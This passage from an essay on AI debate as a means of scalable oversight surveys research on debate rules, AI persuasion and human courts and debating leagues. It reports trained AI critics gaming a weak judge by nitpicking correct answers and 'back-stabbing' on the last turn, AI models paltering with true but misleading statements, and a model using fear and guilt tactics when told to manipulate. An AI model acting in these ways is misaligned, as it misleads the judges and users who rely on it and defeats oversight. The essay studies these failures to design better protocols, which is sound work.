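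The same difficulty affects how much anyone can learn from a win. On AXRP, Barnes noted that a debater's win is evidence for an answer only if the opponent raised the relevant criticisms. Irving and colleagues compare debate to watching two professionals play Go, where an amateur can't evaluate the moves but can reasonably guess that the winner is the better player. But Go is scored by fixed rules, whereas a debater can win with arguments that only look good to the judge.

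### Who should choose

Letting the opponent choose which objection to press makes sense in the prime-counting game, where the opponent looks for the false count and the judge can check a single number. In the kidney debate, the same rule lets the opponent look for the judge's weakness instead.

Barnes and colleagues had not settled on a rule for choosing among challenged objections, so in the meantime they let the dishonest debater choose, "in order to be conservative". This is useful for testing a protocol, because honest debaters who win under those conditions should also win under a more favorable rule, but it is a poor way to run a debate whose verdict people intend to use.

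Kovařík and Carey note that designers can leave some rules for the judge to carry out, so the judge could choose which objection to press. The judge has no stake in the outcome and may pick what seems most important. But the judge knows least about where the flaw is, and the advocates could use their speeches to try to influence the choice.

A random draw is harder to influence, but a debater can still skew it by adding trivial objections. The OpenAI rules let each debater raise any number of objections within 250 characters. If an honest debater raises one serious objection and the opponent raises four trivial ones, a draw from all five picks the serious one 20% of the time.

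When the OpenAI team let a randomly drawn debater choose which objection to press, dishonest debaters could keep returning to the same question, which the team called looping. For example, an advocate might argue that kidney sales are exploitative because they treat sellers unfairly, and that they treat sellers unfairly because they are exploitative.

The team called the points it deducted for each choice a recursion payment. After each round, both debaters state whether they are willing to pay:

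- If neither is willing, the debate ends and the judge compares the two answers as they stand.
- If one is willing, that debater pays and chooses.
- If both are willing, a random draw decides which of them gets to choose.

Suppose a win is worth 100 points and each choice takes away 2. An advocate who goes around the circle ten times has lost 20 points and still has nothing the judge can check. The opponent can offer a different answer and refuse to give up any points, so the advocate must either keep losing points or leave the claim unsupported. An honest debater whose argument ends after three steps loses 6 points, reaches something the judge can check and wins.

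The fee has to be small because some honest arguments are long. In the prime-counting game, finding a false count among a trillion numbers takes 40 choices. At 2 points per choice, Bob would lose 80 points, so pursuing the error to the end would be worthwhile only if he had more than an 80% chance of winning.

Recursion payments discourage advocates from pressing points that don't advance the debate, but they don't make advocates choose the most important point. In the kidney example, pressing the safety figures instead of debt raises the opponent's chance of winning from 45% to 70%. With 100 points at stake, the opponent would choose the safety figures even if it meant giving up 20 more points. The loop about exploitation shows why the rule suits factual questions better than moral ones. A factual dispute can end in something the judge can look up, while a moral one may end with each advocate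 relying on a principle that the judge finds plausible.

### Critics that learned to attack everything

Fixed roles can create the same incentive even when debaters don't choose among branches. Wells and colleagues (2026) trained AI debaters with a protocol called propose-critique-decide. A proposer solves a problem, a critic attacks the solution, and a judge decides whether to accept it. The critic gains when the judge rejects the solution, even if the solution is correct.

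Qwen3-30B-A3B Instruct played both debaters. The problems were competition mathematics questions from the harder levels of the MATH collection. The judge was Llama 3.1 8B, a much weaker model, in some runs and the same Qwen model in others. In the short version of the protocol, the debate ended after one critique. In the longer version, the proposer could reply and the critic then spoke last. The researchers compared both versions with training on the judge's verdicts without a critic and with training on the known answers.

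Accuracy on problems outside the training set rose in every run. With the weaker judge, debate finished between the other two methods, as the researchers had expected. With the stronger judge, the methods differed little, perhaps because that judge could tell right from wrong solutions almost perfectly at the start.

The critics, however, learned to critique every solution extremely harshly, repeatedly declaring it incomplete or short of a proof. The longer version's extra turns gave the proposer a chance to answer criticism, but they also let critics learn what Wells and colleagues call a "back-stab": the critic agreed with the solution in its first turn, then declared it incorrect in its last turn, when the proposer could no longer reply.

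After about 50 training steps in the longer version, the weaker judge's verdicts became much less accurate, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. The same happened to the stronger judge, but more slowly and less severely. Even so, the solutions kept improving.

That is possible because training only needs the judge to favor correct solutions on average. The proposer attempted each problem eight times, and training reinforced the attempts with above-average rewards for that problem. If the judge accepts only 20% of correct solutions and 5% of wrong ones, a correct solution is four times as likely to be rewarded. But using the same debates to decide which solutions to accept would reject 80% of the correct ones.

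Wells and colleagues treat these runs as an illustration. They report one run per setting on one set of problems, and they put more work into the instructions for debate than into those for training without a critic. They did not test how much telling debaters to seek the truth contributed. But Kenton and colleagues' critics, which used different models, also learned to nitpick correct solutions, so the behavior is probably not unique to this experiment.

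Wells and colleagues blame the protocol for giving the critic the last word and no reward for honesty. They suggest a large penalty for the critic if the proposer can show that a critique is spurious, and final statements that both sides write at the same time. Simultaneous statements would prevent the back-stab, but a critic that gains only from rejections would still have no reason to admit that a solution is correct. The penalty would give it a reason, provided that someone can recognize a spurious critique. In these runs the judge would have had to do so, but the judge had already believed many spurious critiques.

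They leave open whether such patches will produce a robust protocol or whether designers will have to keep fixing subtler failures as they appear. Giving both debaters the same job may not solve the problem either. When both debaters could propose answers, they often gave essentially the same one and then argued about superficial or irrelevant details.

### What the judge does with an objection

A critic without this motive can be much more useful. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* used a critic that could agree or disagree with a solution and was not trained to win. The researchers compared this with consultancy, in which the proposer defends its solution without a critic. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal later added mathematics to the original programming problems and logic puzzles, for a total of eight combinations of subject and models.

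The critic raised the judge's balanced accuracy, which is the average of its accuracy on correct solutions and on wrong ones, by 5.8 to 14.3 percentage points in five of the eight combinations. It made no clear difference in the other three. For example, Gemini 3 Flash could solve only 12.5% of the logic puzzles, but when it judged solutions by the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro, its balanced accuracy was 14 points higher with a critic than without one. The original experiments suggest that most of the benefit came from rejecting wrong solutions, because the critic gave the judge something specific to check, such as an input that would make a program fail.

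For the critic to help in those experiments, it had to be better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge had to test the critic's objections instead of just summarizing them. Every model was better at checking solutions than at writing them, including those whose critiques didn't help, so that advantage alone was not enough.

The researchers counted how often judges who reached correct verdicts had worked through the problem themselves. In the combinations where debate helped, judges did so 91–100% of the time with a critic. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B did so 67–82% of the time without a critic but only 16–31% of the time with one, apparently because it relied on the critic's opinion instead of checking.

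Because these rates cover only correct verdicts, they don't show how carefully a judge checks when it is about to make a mistake. In the later study by Elasky and colleagues, one Qwen judge's recall (the share of cases it identified correctly) was 87.5% when the critic was right and 46.6% when the critic was wrong. Some of that drop must come from problem difficulty, since the problems critics get wrong are harder. But the researchers think the judges were probably "rubber stamping" the critic's view despite instructions to verify it.

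A judge who does this will do well with a reliable critic but badly with one that has learned to attack everything. A commenter on the study objected that a critic free to agree is part of a grading system, not an opponent in a debate. The researchers accept that their version isn't adversarial and plan to study what happens under training.

They also found that rebuttals added little. For the combinations where debate helped in the original experiments, judges gave the same verdict 94–99% of the time whether they read the full debate or only the opening statements. If that holds more widely, which objection is raised first matters far more than anything the debaters say about it afterward.

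In the kidney debate, the judge could check whether the safety figures came from unpaid donors, but could not calculate whether debt makes consent meaningless. Telling the judge to rely only on verified objections would therefore favor advocates who press small points of fact over those who raise the central moral issue.

### The best rules when time is short

Economists have studied a simpler version of the problem in which advocates can't lie and the listener has time for only a few arguments. *Debates and Decisions* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2001) models a question with five aspects, each favoring one of two debaters. The listener wants to choose the side that more aspects favor. The debaters know which side each aspect favors, but the listener can hear only two arguments in total, each showing that one aspect favors the speaker.

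There are 32 ways in which the five aspects can fall. A rule's quality depends on how many of them lead to the wrong decision:

| Rule | Wrong decisions out of 32 |
|---|---|
| One debater speaks and wins by showing any two favorable aspects. | 10 |
| One debater speaks and must show two aspects from the same group: 1, 2 and 3, or 4 and 5. | 4 |
| Both speak at the same time, under the best possible rule. | 5 |
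| One speaks and the other replies, under the best possible rule. | 3 |

Grouping the aspects helps because a debater with at least three favorable ones must have two in the same group, so the rule never rejects a debater who deserves to win. It makes a mistake only when a debater has exactly two favorable aspects and both are in the same group, which can happen in four ways.

When the second debater can reply, the best rule specifies which replies count. If the first debater raises aspect 1, the second wins only by raising aspect 2, and if the first raises aspect 3, the second wins only by raising aspect 4, even though all five aspects are equally important. A second debater who doesn't raise the required aspect reveals that it also favors the first.

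People seem to reason in a similar way. Glazer and Rubinstein asked 58 students to imagine debating which of two television channels is better, using an expert's report for each weekday. The opponent has quoted Tuesday's report, and the student can answer with either Wednesday's or Thursday's. About 69% thought Wednesday's was the better reply. Wednesday's report is no more informative than Thursday's, but a student who skips it seems to admit that the opponent's channel was better that day.

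A judge in the kidney debate might likewise suspect that an opponent who attacks the safety figures has no good answer about consent. This inference is sound only if the opponent would have preferred to discuss consent. An opponent who knows that the judge overreacts to medical figures will attack the safety figures even if they have an excellent argument about consent.

Glazer and Rubinstein also describe a debate that never produces the wrong outcome. One debater lists three favorable aspects, and the other wins only by showing that one of them is false. This is very close to recursion, and letting the opponent choose which aspect to challenge is ideal in this setting.

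The result depends on a judge who can't be misled. Suppose the second debater can always persuade the judge that aspect 5 is unfavorable to the first. The first debater can leave it out if three others are favorable, but loses unfairly when aspect 5 is one of exactly three favorable aspects, which happens in 6 of the 32 cases. The judge would make the same six mistakes after hearing about all five aspects, so the opponent's choice adds no error here. The choice does add error in the kidney debate, where a minor objection can decide the outcome as easily as a major one.

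Another approach is to let chance determine which evidence counts. Heckett and Conitzer (2025), in *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate*, imagine a politician who asks two economists whether raising the minimum wage has helped productivity. One has 32 supporting examples and the other has 8. Each gives four examples that the politician can check, so both have more than enough. The politician could announce beforehand that examples from countries with seven-letter names will count for more. The length of a country's name has nothing to do with wages, but the economist with 32 examples is more likely to have some that qualify.

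In a more general version, the politician publishes a random ranking of possible answers, and the economist who gives the higher-ranked answer wins. The economist with less evidence has 8 examples and the other has 32. If an answer is a single example, the economist with less evidence wins 20% of the time. If an answer is a set of four examples, that economist can form 70 sets and the other can form 35,960, so the economist with less evidence wins only about 0.2% of the time.

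Under such a rule, an advocate gains nothing by choosing the most vivid example. But the rule counts every piece of evidence equally, so one decisive objection to kidney sales would probably lose to a dozen minor points in their favor. Advocates could also improve their odds by dividing one point into several.

### When rivals bring out the truth

Rules about who speaks may matter less if competition brings out all the relevant facts anyway. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, examined this idea for parties who provide verifiable information. They found that a sophisticated and well-informed decision-maker may not need competition. For instance, a judge who knows that an advocate has the surgical records can take silence about them as a sign that they hurt the advocate's case. If the judge is naive or poorly informed, competition is not generally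 enough, but it can make up for the judge's limitations if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed.

Gentzkow and Kamenica explain that the central condition is that at least one party must want the facts known, whatever they are. A two-sided debate comes close to meeting it, because a fact that hurts one advocate usually helps the other. The facts must also be hard to misrepresent. Vaccari (2023) notes that a decision-maker can rely on well-informed rivals when the drawbacks of misreporting are large enough to deter it.

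AI debates meet some of the conditions for this kind of result better than others:

| Condition | Debates about mathematics or programs | The kidney debate |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody gains by revealing each relevant fact. | Usually, if one side wins whatever the other loses. | Often, but a fact that supports a compromise may help neither side. |
| Advocates can't get away with false statements. | Yes, if a program can test them, but a weak judge may believe a false critique. | Only for facts that the judge can look up. |
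| The advocates know the relevant facts. | Often, except for flaws that neither can locate. | Less often, because nobody knows exactly how a legal market would develop. |
| There is room to reveal the facts. | Only if the decisive error fits within the limits. | No, because each round pursues one objection. |
| The facts determine the answer. | Yes. | No, because people can weigh the same facts differently. |

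Even a debate with plenty of room for argument may favor one side. In *Pro Arguments, Con Arguments and Status Quo Bias*, Spiegler models debates over several issues and finds that arguments against an option affect the result more than arguments for it. Some arguments that count equally against the current policy and a comprehensive reform still favor the current policy. Since most countries ban kidney sales, a format built around objections may help the advocate against sales before either side has chosen an objection.

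## Whether a neutral tone weakens persuasion

The kidney rule on neutral wording still lets advocates choose their facts, so its value depends on how much of their influence comes from emotive language. Recent experiments suggest that AI systems persuade mostly through facts.

### Persuading with facts

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 AI models try to change the opinions of 76,977 UK adults on 707 political issues. The models ranged from very small ones to GPT-4.5 and an early version of Grok 3. Participants rated their agreement with a position on a scale from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average.

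The researchers gave each AI one of eight instructions at random. The basic instruction was to be as persuasive as possible, while others were to use stories, appeals to the person's moral values, or facts and evidence. The instruction to use facts worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points compared with 8.3 for the basic one. Appeals to moral values did worse than the basic instruction.

Conversations with more factual claims tended to be more persuasive, and each additional claim was associated with a further opinion shift of about 0.3 points. When told to use facts, one version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, up from fewer than 10, but the share that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%.

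The team also trained a model to predict which replies would change people's minds, then used it to choose among at least 12 candidates at each turn. With open models, this raised persuasiveness by 2.3 points, added about one claim per conversation and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points, though neither change to the claims was a goal. A debater trained to win votes might also start making more claims, with a smaller share of them accurate, and a rule on tone would not prevent this.

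The errors themselves don't seem to persuade people. When a large Llama model was told to make up information, its claims became less accurate but no more persuasive. Inaccuracy seems to be a side effect of making many claims, so an honest advocate should also be able to persuade with facts.

None of this shows how much emotion adds, because an AI told to use facts can still use emotive language. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, came closer by removing one ingredient at a time. In their first experiment, GPT-4 tried to talk 1,290 Americans out of a conspiracy theory they believed:

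| Instruction to the AI | Average fall in belief, on a 100-point scale |
|---|---|
| Persuade with reasons and evidence | 10.9 |
| Inform instead of persuading | 11.6 |
| Persuade, but keep replies short | 13.8 |
| Persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |

Without evidence, the AI used far more stories and metaphors and appealed more to empathy, but it was only about a third as persuasive as usual. Telling it to inform people did not detectably reduce its persuasiveness. The short replies contained about a third fewer claims and were at least as persuasive, so the number of claims can't be the whole explanation.

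The experiment could not reliably detect differences smaller than about six or seven points, so emotive language could still add a few points. Evidence also strongly contradicts many conspiracy theories, which gives a factual persuader an unusually good case, whereas both sides of the kidney debate have facts to use.

### Champion debaters and short messages

Facts also seem to explain why AI systems now persuade better than skilled people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with groups that included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues and were paid to research them for about eight hours. The AI systems still moved opinions 4.6 points further.

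The AI systems' advantage over human persuaders was not due to more forceful language. They used fewer words that express certainty or extremes than the people did, though they also hedged less. Adjusting for these habits didn't reduce their advantage. Human persuaders also did no better when they relied mainly on stories, shared values or listening instead of facts.

How much the AI could write did matter. Its replies averaged 294 words, compared with 54 for the debaters. When the researchers limited it to human length and speed, its claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and it did no better than debaters who had practiced against it. The limits removed about 4 of its 14 points of influence. A word limit might therefore restrain a calm, factual advocate more than a rule on tone would, although this test restricted speed as well as length.

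Factual prose can also stir emotion. In a separate experiment, the researchers told Claude Opus 4.6 to give people concrete facts about what donations to Save the Children achieve. People gave the charity about 15 pence more of a £1 bonus than they did after talking to professional canvassers, and they rated the AI higher for stirring their emotions. Those ratings may partly reflect a general feeling that the AI was convincing. Still, a neutral sentence about what a kidney would do for one patient could move a judge as much as a plea.

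### Quiet influence over eight weeks

If calm persuasion works because people don't notice it, hidden persuasion might work even better. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla tested this on 3,160 people in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026). For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that secretly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. A second group used an ordinary chatbot, and a third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

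The hidden arguments moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The open conversation moved them by 0.36, equivalent to 21 points. This is good evidence that occasional hidden persuasion has little effect in ordinary use. It is much weaker evidence about the effect of a calm tone, because the open conversation may have been just as calm. The groups also received different amounts of argument, since the hidden chatbot could argue only when the subject came up. Unlike that chatbot's users, a debate judge reads arguments about the question throughout and knows that both advocates want to win.

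IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Finds Gemini Can Shift People's Beliefs and Spending* describes a Google DeepMind experiment with 10,101 people. Gemini 3 Pro used tactics such as appeals to fear or guilt in 30.3% of its replies when researchers told it to manipulate people. When they gave it a hidden goal but told it not to deceive anyone, the figure fell to 8.8%, yet some people's beliefs still shifted. How often the model used these tactics did not consistently predict how well it persuaded, so counting emotive phrases in debate transcripts would be a poor way to judge whether a rule on tone had worked.

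### Misleading with true statements

A calm advocate who avoids lies can still mislead the judge by paltering, which means using true statements to create a false impression. Paltering goes further than leaving a fact out, because the advocate offers a true statement that suggests the wrong conclusion.

Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2017), in *Artful Paltering*, asked 550 people to imagine selling a used car that had twice failed to start in the past year. A buyer asks whether it has ever had problems. Some participants could either admit the problems or lie that there had been none. Others could either admit them or reply that the car drives smoothly and started without trouble last week at −5 °F, which was also true. The researchers fixed the chance of a sale for each answer:

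| Misleading answer available | Participants who chose it | Chance of a sale | Sales won by misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lie | 55% | 80% | 44% |
| A palter | 71% | 60% | 43% |

An honest answer had a 30% chance of making the sale. Paltering, which means misleading someone with true statements, was less effective than lying, but people used it more readily, so it would have won almost as many sales. The near-tie depends on chances the researchers made up, but it shows how a ban on lying could achieve very little even when the best remaining tactic is weaker.

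AI systems may do something similar. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) told AI models to argue for conspiracy theories that people were unsure about. Telling the AI to use only accurate information greatly reduced its overall success. But when it complied, it kept 64% of its usual effect, and the researchers think it "appears to palter", which means to mislead with true statements.

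Here is how an advocate for kidney sales might do it, using invented figures:

> In the licensed program's first year, 1,000 people sold a kidney. None died during surgery. Six weeks later, 940 said they would make the same choice again. Clinics paid an average of $5,000, more than a farm worker earns in a year. Over the same year, the number of patients waiting for a kidney fell by 600.

Every sentence is true, and an editor enforcing the rule on neutral wording would find nothing to remove. But the advocate also knows the following:

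| What the speech reports | What it leaves out |
|---|---|
| Nobody died during surgery. | Four sellers died of complications within a month. |
| After six weeks, 940 sellers would choose the same again. | After three years, only 430 would. |
| Clinics paid an average of $5,000. | Brokers took an average of $3,500 of it. |
| The waiting list fell by 600. | Hospitals removed 500 patients who had become too ill for a transplant. |

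The speech makes the program seem safe, popular with sellers, well paid and effective. The facts it omits weaken all four impressions, though they don't contradict any sentence in it. They don't settle whether sales should be legal, but a judge who learned them later would probably feel misled.

### Evidence in debates about COVID-19

An opponent who knows the missing facts can supply them. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, provide some evidence on how much this helps. They recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with skeptical ones, to judge claims that experts had checked against scientific papers. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block fewer aerosols than surgical masks.

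In some sessions, two copies of GPT-4o argued for opposite answers over three rounds. In others, a single copy argued for one answer, which was correct half the time. In both formats, the judges could ask questions.

| Format | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Two debaters | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| One adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |

The researchers then used two AI models to identify the tactics in each session. Debaters most often presented evidence that conflicted with a claim, doing so about 67% of the time. Stories and appeals to empathy were rare.

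One interpretation is that the debaters relied on evidence instead of rhetoric, and judges became more accurate. Rahman and colleagues take this view, suggesting that debate encourages people to reason about the evidence.

But advisers may instead have used evidence rhetorically. Single advisers arguing for a false answer presented conflicting evidence 43–48% of the time, not much less often than those arguing for a true one (52–56%). Judges who started with the right answer kept it only 49% of the time when a wrong adviser challenged them. Correct advisers still had an advantage, winning over about 75% of the judges who started with a wrong answer.

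The results for single advisers fit the second reading better. Like the debaters, the advisers relied mainly on evidence and rarely on emotion, yet judges who heard them didn't become more accurate. The improvement in debates must have come from something other than the factual style, most likely the presence of an opponent. The study also doesn't show that debaters switched from emotion to evidence, because the researchers gave the AI systems sources, asked for arguments based on evidence, and had no emotive debates for comparison.

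### Whether the opponent can fill the gaps

Hearing an opposing debater protected many correct judgments. Among judges who began with the right answer, 12–20% abandoned it after a debate, depending on their initial confidence, compared with 27–41% after hearing one adviser. In the conspiracy experiments by Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, later corrections reversed the effect of the misleading conversations. However, three in ten verdicts were still wrong after the COVID-19 debates, and debate's advantage over a single adviser was not statistically significant among skeptics.

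Judges need this help because they are poor at spotting errors themselves. In the study with elite debaters, Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.05) between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and listeners' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. Paltering should be even harder to notice, because checking each statement would only confirm that it is true.

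The opponent must know what is missing. Both COVID-19 debaters were copies of the same model and had sources to draw on. If only the advocate for sales has seen the three-year survey of kidney sellers, the opponent can point out that six weeks is a short time but can't tell the judge that support fell to 430. A direct question might help. Rogers and colleagues found that people judge a palter more harshly when it answers a question than when the speaker volunteers it, so an advocate who dodges a question about later surveys risks a harsher judgment.

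The opponent also needs room to respond. All four missing facts would fit in about 40 words, and in an open debate, stating them might undo most of the damage. But under the third kidney rule, the debate follows only one objection. If the opponent raises the four deaths, the advocate can reply that four in 1,000 is an acceptable risk. If the judge agrees, the advocate wins the whole debate without any discussion of the brokers' share. The opponent's corrections can also mislead. "Only 430 would sell again" sounds much worse if the opponent omits that researchers couldn't find 400 of the sellers.

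### Whether calm speech earns more trust

A neutral tone could make an advocate more persuasive if it led the judge to trust the advocate's selection of facts. When Costello, Pennycook and Rand warned one group that an AI would try to change their minds, its effect was 9.1 points, compared with 10.9 in the standard version. When they told another group that the conversation was a debate, the effect was 11.9. Neither result differed clearly from the standard version, which suggests that the AI's influence didn't depend much on seeming impartial. But the experiment changed only what people were told about the AI's purpose and kept its tone the same, so it didn't test the effect of tone.

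Across three experiments, each extra point of trust in AI on a seven-point scale was associated with about two more points of belief change, though even people with little trust changed their minds considerably. Trust is also a poor guide to honesty, since people who talked to an AI promoting a conspiracy theory ended up trusting AI more than those whose AI had argued against one. Stanford GSB's *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* describes experiments in which people were more open to an opposing view when they thought it came from AI. Judges may therefore trust an AI debater for reasons unrelated to its tone.

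None of these experiments varied the tone while keeping the facts the same. A direct test would need four versions of the kidney speech. Suppose these percentages of judges supported legal sales after reading them:

| | Neutral wording | Emotive wording |
|---|---|---|
| All the main facts | 50% | 58% |
| Selected facts | 62% | 65% |

Here the ban on emotive language lowers support by eight points when the advocate gives all the main facts, but by only three when the advocate selects them. One possible explanation is that judges are less suspicious of a calm speaker. Another is that the selected facts had already persuaded most of the judges whom emotive language would have swayed. Asking the judges how much they trusted each speech, and whether they thought anything was missing, would help distinguish between these explanations. Repeating the test with an opponent's reply would show how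 much of the 12-point gain from selecting facts remains once judges hear what the advocate left out.

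## What happened when human debates and courts restricted rhetoric

Courts and debating leagues restricted persuasion long before AI researchers did, so their advocates have had decades or even centuries to adapt. The records of these institutions show what advocates tried after a rule was introduced. It is usually hard to say what the rule caused, though, because none of the institutions compared verdicts with and without it, as the four versions of the kidney speech would.

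### Keeping to the point in ancient Athens

Most lawsuits in classical Athens went to popular courts, where speakers told large citizen juries about their own military service and their opponents' disreputable relatives. Lanni (2005), in *Relevance in Athenian Courts*, calls such material one of the most striking features of the speeches. But the Areopagus, a court of former officials that tried intentional killings, required speakers to keep to the matter at issue, which ruled out lists of public services and attacks on character. Two writers who lived centuries later say that the ban also covered emotional appeals and that a herald silenced speakers who broke it.

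Aristotle remarks at the start of the *Rhetoric* that rhetoricians would have nothing left to say if every trial followed this rule, but the surviving speeches suggest that he was too optimistic. *The Homicide Courts and the Dikasteria* (Lanni, 2000) examines the six that remain from Athens's homicide courts, four of them written for the Areopagus. Only three passages mention a speaker's services or anyone's character, and in two of these the speaker breaks the rule and then stops himself. One defendant briefly attacks his opponent's military record, then says he could tell the court much more if the law allowed it. Lanni compares this to a modern lawyer who deliberately mentions inadmissible evidence, knowing that the judge will tell the jury to ignore it.

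Prosecutors in the popular courts did not need such tricks. In one trial there over a killing, the prosecutor spent six sections of his speech on the defendant's character and family, including one brother executed for treason and another for stealing clothes.

The rule had less effect on appeals to pity. All four Areopagus speeches make them, perhaps because the judges were more tolerant of them. Speakers could also use the rule against each other. In a case about a death during the training of a chorus, the defendant accused the prosecutors of raising irrelevant slanders about how he had run the training. Lanni thinks the complaint was unfounded, because the case depended on whether he was responsible for what happened during it.

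Wolpert, in *Ethical Arguments in Athenian Homicide Courts*, doubts that the rule changed much. He finds that references to public services were not significantly rarer in the homicide courts, and that arguments about character were still essential there but took a different form, which would be displacement in the strict sense. However, six speeches are too few to rule out a real difference, and the mix of speakers also favors Lanni's comparison. Defendants gave five of the six homicide speeches, and Athenian defendants cited their public services about twice as often as prosecutors in private cases, so one would expect more such references without the rule.

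The Areopagus's rule most likely reduced open attacks and boasting, turned some of them into hints, and left appeals to pity unchanged. The judges may have contributed as much to these effects as the rule did. They served for life and probably had a median age in the fifties, so speakers may have expected boasting not to impress them even without the rule.

### Speed in American debate

In American policy debate, two teams of two students argue for and against a government policy. Judges usually treat an argument as conceded if the other team doesn't answer it. This makes it harder for judges to base decisions on their own opinions or on which team sounded better, but it rewards a team for raising more arguments than its opponents have time to answer. Many debaters now speak at about 300 words a minute, roughly twice the speed of conversation.

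The speech times make fast talking hard to avoid. In a high school round, the team against the policy gives an eight-minute speech and a five-minute speech, with only a few minutes of questions in between. The other team then has five minutes to answer both. If the opponents made one argument every 30 seconds, the team has 26 to answer and about 11 seconds for each, enough for fewer than 30 words at a normal pace. A debater who speaks slowly will leave arguments unanswered and probably lose.

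In policy debate, a convention that limited one kind of influence made another more valuable. A beautiful voice matters less than it does in front of an ordinary audience, but the number of arguments matters more. Quantity should matter less in the AI protocols where one refuted point decides the debate. Nobody knows whether the verdicts got better or worse, because the topics have no known correct answers to check them against.

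Teachers who disliked the result founded new formats that an ordinary listener could follow:

| Format | Founded | How it was meant to stay accessible | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| CEDA (Cross Examination Debate Association), for colleges | 1971 | Topics about values, and speeches suited to a general audience | Delivery sped up during the 1980s. In 1996, CEDA and the older college format began to share a policy topic, and the two styles largely merged. |
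| Lincoln-Douglas, for high schools | About 1980 | One debater on each side, arguing about values | Debates at national tournaments became fast and technical. Many local leagues stayed slower. |
| Public Forum, for high schools | 2002 | Topics from the news, and judges with no debating background | Some national tournaments have sped up, but lay judges are still common, and this format has drifted least. |

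CEDA is the clearest failure, since within 25 years it resembled what its founders wanted to escape. Lincoln-Douglas is more informative because it failed in some places and succeeded in others under much the same rules. Judges at national tournaments are often recent debaters who can follow fast speech, while local leagues rely more on parents and teachers who can't. At many large tournaments, teams also rank the available judges beforehand, so judges who dislike speed decide fewer debates.

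The choice of judge seems to have done more to keep debate accessible than the choice of topic or the number of speakers. But students who travel to national tournaments are also more committed and have more coaching, and they might speak faster for any judge. Every league's membership also turns over within a few years, so a change in style may partly reflect who joined.

Experienced debaters also describe adapting to whatever judges reward. One former champion of parliamentary debate, a style with less quoted evidence, says speakers learned to talk very fast and to misuse phrases like "structural reasons" because judges gave them credit for it. A former Lincoln-Douglas competitor says that in the most competitive American formats, little remains fixed except the two sides, the speaking times and the announced topic, and that debaters often don't argue about the topic at all. The same competitor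 found policy debate more engaging than debate for lay audiences and considers it good for students, so people disagree about whether these changes are a decline.

Policy debate also bars new arguments in the second half of the round, and judges are supposed to ignore any that appear. The rule is meant to stop debaters from saving an attack for a last turn that nobody can answer, as AI critics learned to do in training. It seems to work fairly well. A judge who takes careful notes can check whether an argument appeared earlier, which is much easier than deciding whether a speech was manipulative. But because debaters can't add arguments later, they have one more reason to pack their early speeches as full as possible.

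These histories probably make rules look worse than they are, because debaters and coaches write at length about formats that went wrong. They have little to write about when students in a local league have spoken at an ordinary pace for 40 years.

### Emotion and self-interest in modern trials

Modern juries are also made up of lay judges, but courts restrict what lawyers may say to them. American courts generally forbid the "golden rule" argument, in which a lawyer asks jurors to imagine themselves in the place of one of the parties. They also forbid appeals to jurors' own interests, such as the claim that a large award will raise their taxes.

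Suppose a company's truck with faulty brakes has injured a child. The family's lawyer can't ask jurors how they would feel if it had been their child, but can ask the company's safety manager whether a firm that skips brake checks endangers everyone on the road, including, by implication, the jurors. Since about 2009, some lawyers for injured people have used this approach systematically, calling it the reptile strategy, to present the defendant's conduct as a threat to the whole community. Defense lawyers often object that it is the forbidden argument in another form, and judges have disagreed about whether to allow it.

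Lawyers clearly found other ways to make the banned appeal, but it is unclear how much of its persuasive force they kept. A question about brake checks also concerns the company's actual conduct, which jurors are supposed to consider, so some of what replaced the appeal may be better argument.

Evidence rules are stricter because a judge can keep material from the jury entirely. In *Old Chief v. United States*, a man was charged with having a gun after a previous conviction. The Supreme Court held that jurors should learn only that he had the earlier conviction, not that it was for a violent assault (Macleod, 2023). *Can Judges Ignore Inadmissible Information?* (2005) argues that shielding jurors in this way is the best protection, because lawyers can't hint at information the jurors have never heard, as long as no witness mentions it.

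Lawyers usually get around a ban on evidence by offering the same material for another purpose. If somebody warned a driver that she was going too fast, the warning can't be used to prove her speed, but it can be used to prove that she had been warned. The judge lets jurors hear it and tells them to use it only for the permitted purpose, so the protection that remains depends on whether they follow that instruction. In Stetson University's *Pay No Attention to the Man Behind the Curtain* (2025), a law professor tells trial lawyers that the rule allowing this tactic is the most powerful evidence rule because it can justify admitting almost anything.

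### Telling jurors to disregard what they heard

Justice Robert Jackson wrote in 1949 that all practicing lawyers know it is "unmitigated fiction" to think jury instructions can overcome prejudice. A judge in the kidney debate who is told to ignore emotive language would be in a similar position to jurors given such instructions, so the research on jurors is also useful for debates.

*The Impact on Juror Verdicts of Judicial Instruction to Disregard Inadmissible Evidence* (Steblay, Hosch and colleagues, 2006) combined 48 studies covering 8,474 participants. Inadmissible evidence reliably shifted verdicts toward the side it favored, and telling jurors to disregard it did not fully remove the effect. An earlier analysis of 150 results, cited in *The Novel New Jersey Eyewitness Instruction Induces Skepticism but Not Sensitivity*, found an average correlation of only 0.07 between giving jurors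 an instruction and their behavior.

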